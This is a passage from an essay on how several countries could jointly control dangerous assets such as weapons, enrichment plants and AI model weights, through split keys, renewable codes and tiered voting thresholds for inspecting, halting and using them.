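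To require three pieces, the official uses a curve that takes three points to determine. By choosing other curves, the official can reproduce any row of the five-country table, and a more important country can be given extra pieces. If any three of the five pieces open the lock, three countries must withhold theirs to keep it shut. If all five are needed, one country can keep it shut, and an accident that destroys one piece locks everyone out permanently.

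### When the holder can bypass the lock

Dividing a key among several countries gives them no lasting control if the country storing the weapon can open or replace the lock without it. Suppose five countries own a bomb, store it in country A, and fit it with an electronic lock that needs three of their key pieces to open. If A's technicians need six months to remove the lock and build a new firing system, the other four have six months to respond, which helps only if they can agree and act in that time. If A has practised on a copy and needs only two weeks, the lock gives them little time to respond.

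Some dangerous things cannot be locked. A government that seizes enriched uranium can shape it into a bomb without entering a code. An encrypted file is much more secure, because nobody can rebuild a well-chosen key by taking a machine apart. But once the file is decrypted, whoever runs the computer may be able to copy its contents, such as the weights of an AI model. The official who creates the pieces of the key also knows the whole key, at least briefly, unless the members create the pieces jointly.

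Members can instead require a new code every month to keep a machine running. If A seized an enrichment plant that worked this way, the others would stop sending codes and the centrifuges would shut down. A would need to replace the parts that check the codes, which might take its engineers weeks or years. As with the lock on the bomb, the others should judge the system by how long A's best engineers would need to defeat it.

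### Separate thresholds for inspecting, stopping and using

A group that owns something dangerous makes several kinds of decision about it, and the costs of a mistake differ greatly. The members could therefore require few votes to inspect a site, more to stop an activity, and more still to use a weapon. With five countries that judge separately, the rules might be:

| Decision | Votes needed | Justified proposals approved | Unjustified proposals approved |
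|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect a site | 2 | 99.95% | 8.1% |
| Stop an activity | 3 | 99.1% | 0.86% |
| Use a weapon | 4 | 91.9% | 0.046% |

Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning supports this arrangement. An unnecessary inspection wastes a few days and causes some embarrassment, so it makes sense to accept one unjustified request in 12 to miss almost no justified ones. A mistaken attack, however, is irreversible. Inspections can also give members better evidence before they vote on anything drastic. The Chemical Weapons Convention already works roughly this way, because an accuser can get an inspection easily, while collective punishment requires a further decision by the member states.

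The members may argue about which threshold applies. If three countries order a power reactor to close in midwinter, they may call this stopping an activity, while the country that loses its electricity calls it an attack. The members may then fight over the vote on how to classify the order. American officials had the same worry in 1948 about a Soviet "double veto".

Inspections that are easy to demand also carry more risk for some countries than for others. Two hostile neighbours could repeatedly demand access to a country's sites and use what they learned to plan an attack. The country might then refuse to join unless it could block some inspections. Limiting what inspectors may see and capping how many requests each country can make in a year would reduce this danger.

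A rule that lets a minority of members stop an operation suits some capabilities badly. It is reasonable for an AI training run or an enrichment plant, which members can usually pause safely. But blocking the launch of a missile interceptor lets the incoming missile through. A member that attacked the others might need only one ally's vote besides its own to disable their defence.

The argument for a lower threshold for inspection than for use is strong, especially if the treaty lists which decisions belong in each class. A time limit would be better than a fixed threshold for decisions to stop an activity. Two countries could halt an activity for 30 days. It would then resume unless three voted to extend the halt, and the same two could not halt it again without new evidence. This would give a worried minority time to investigate but not the power to extend the halt alone. The treaty would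 need to exempt interceptors and other capabilities for which even a short halt could be disastrous.
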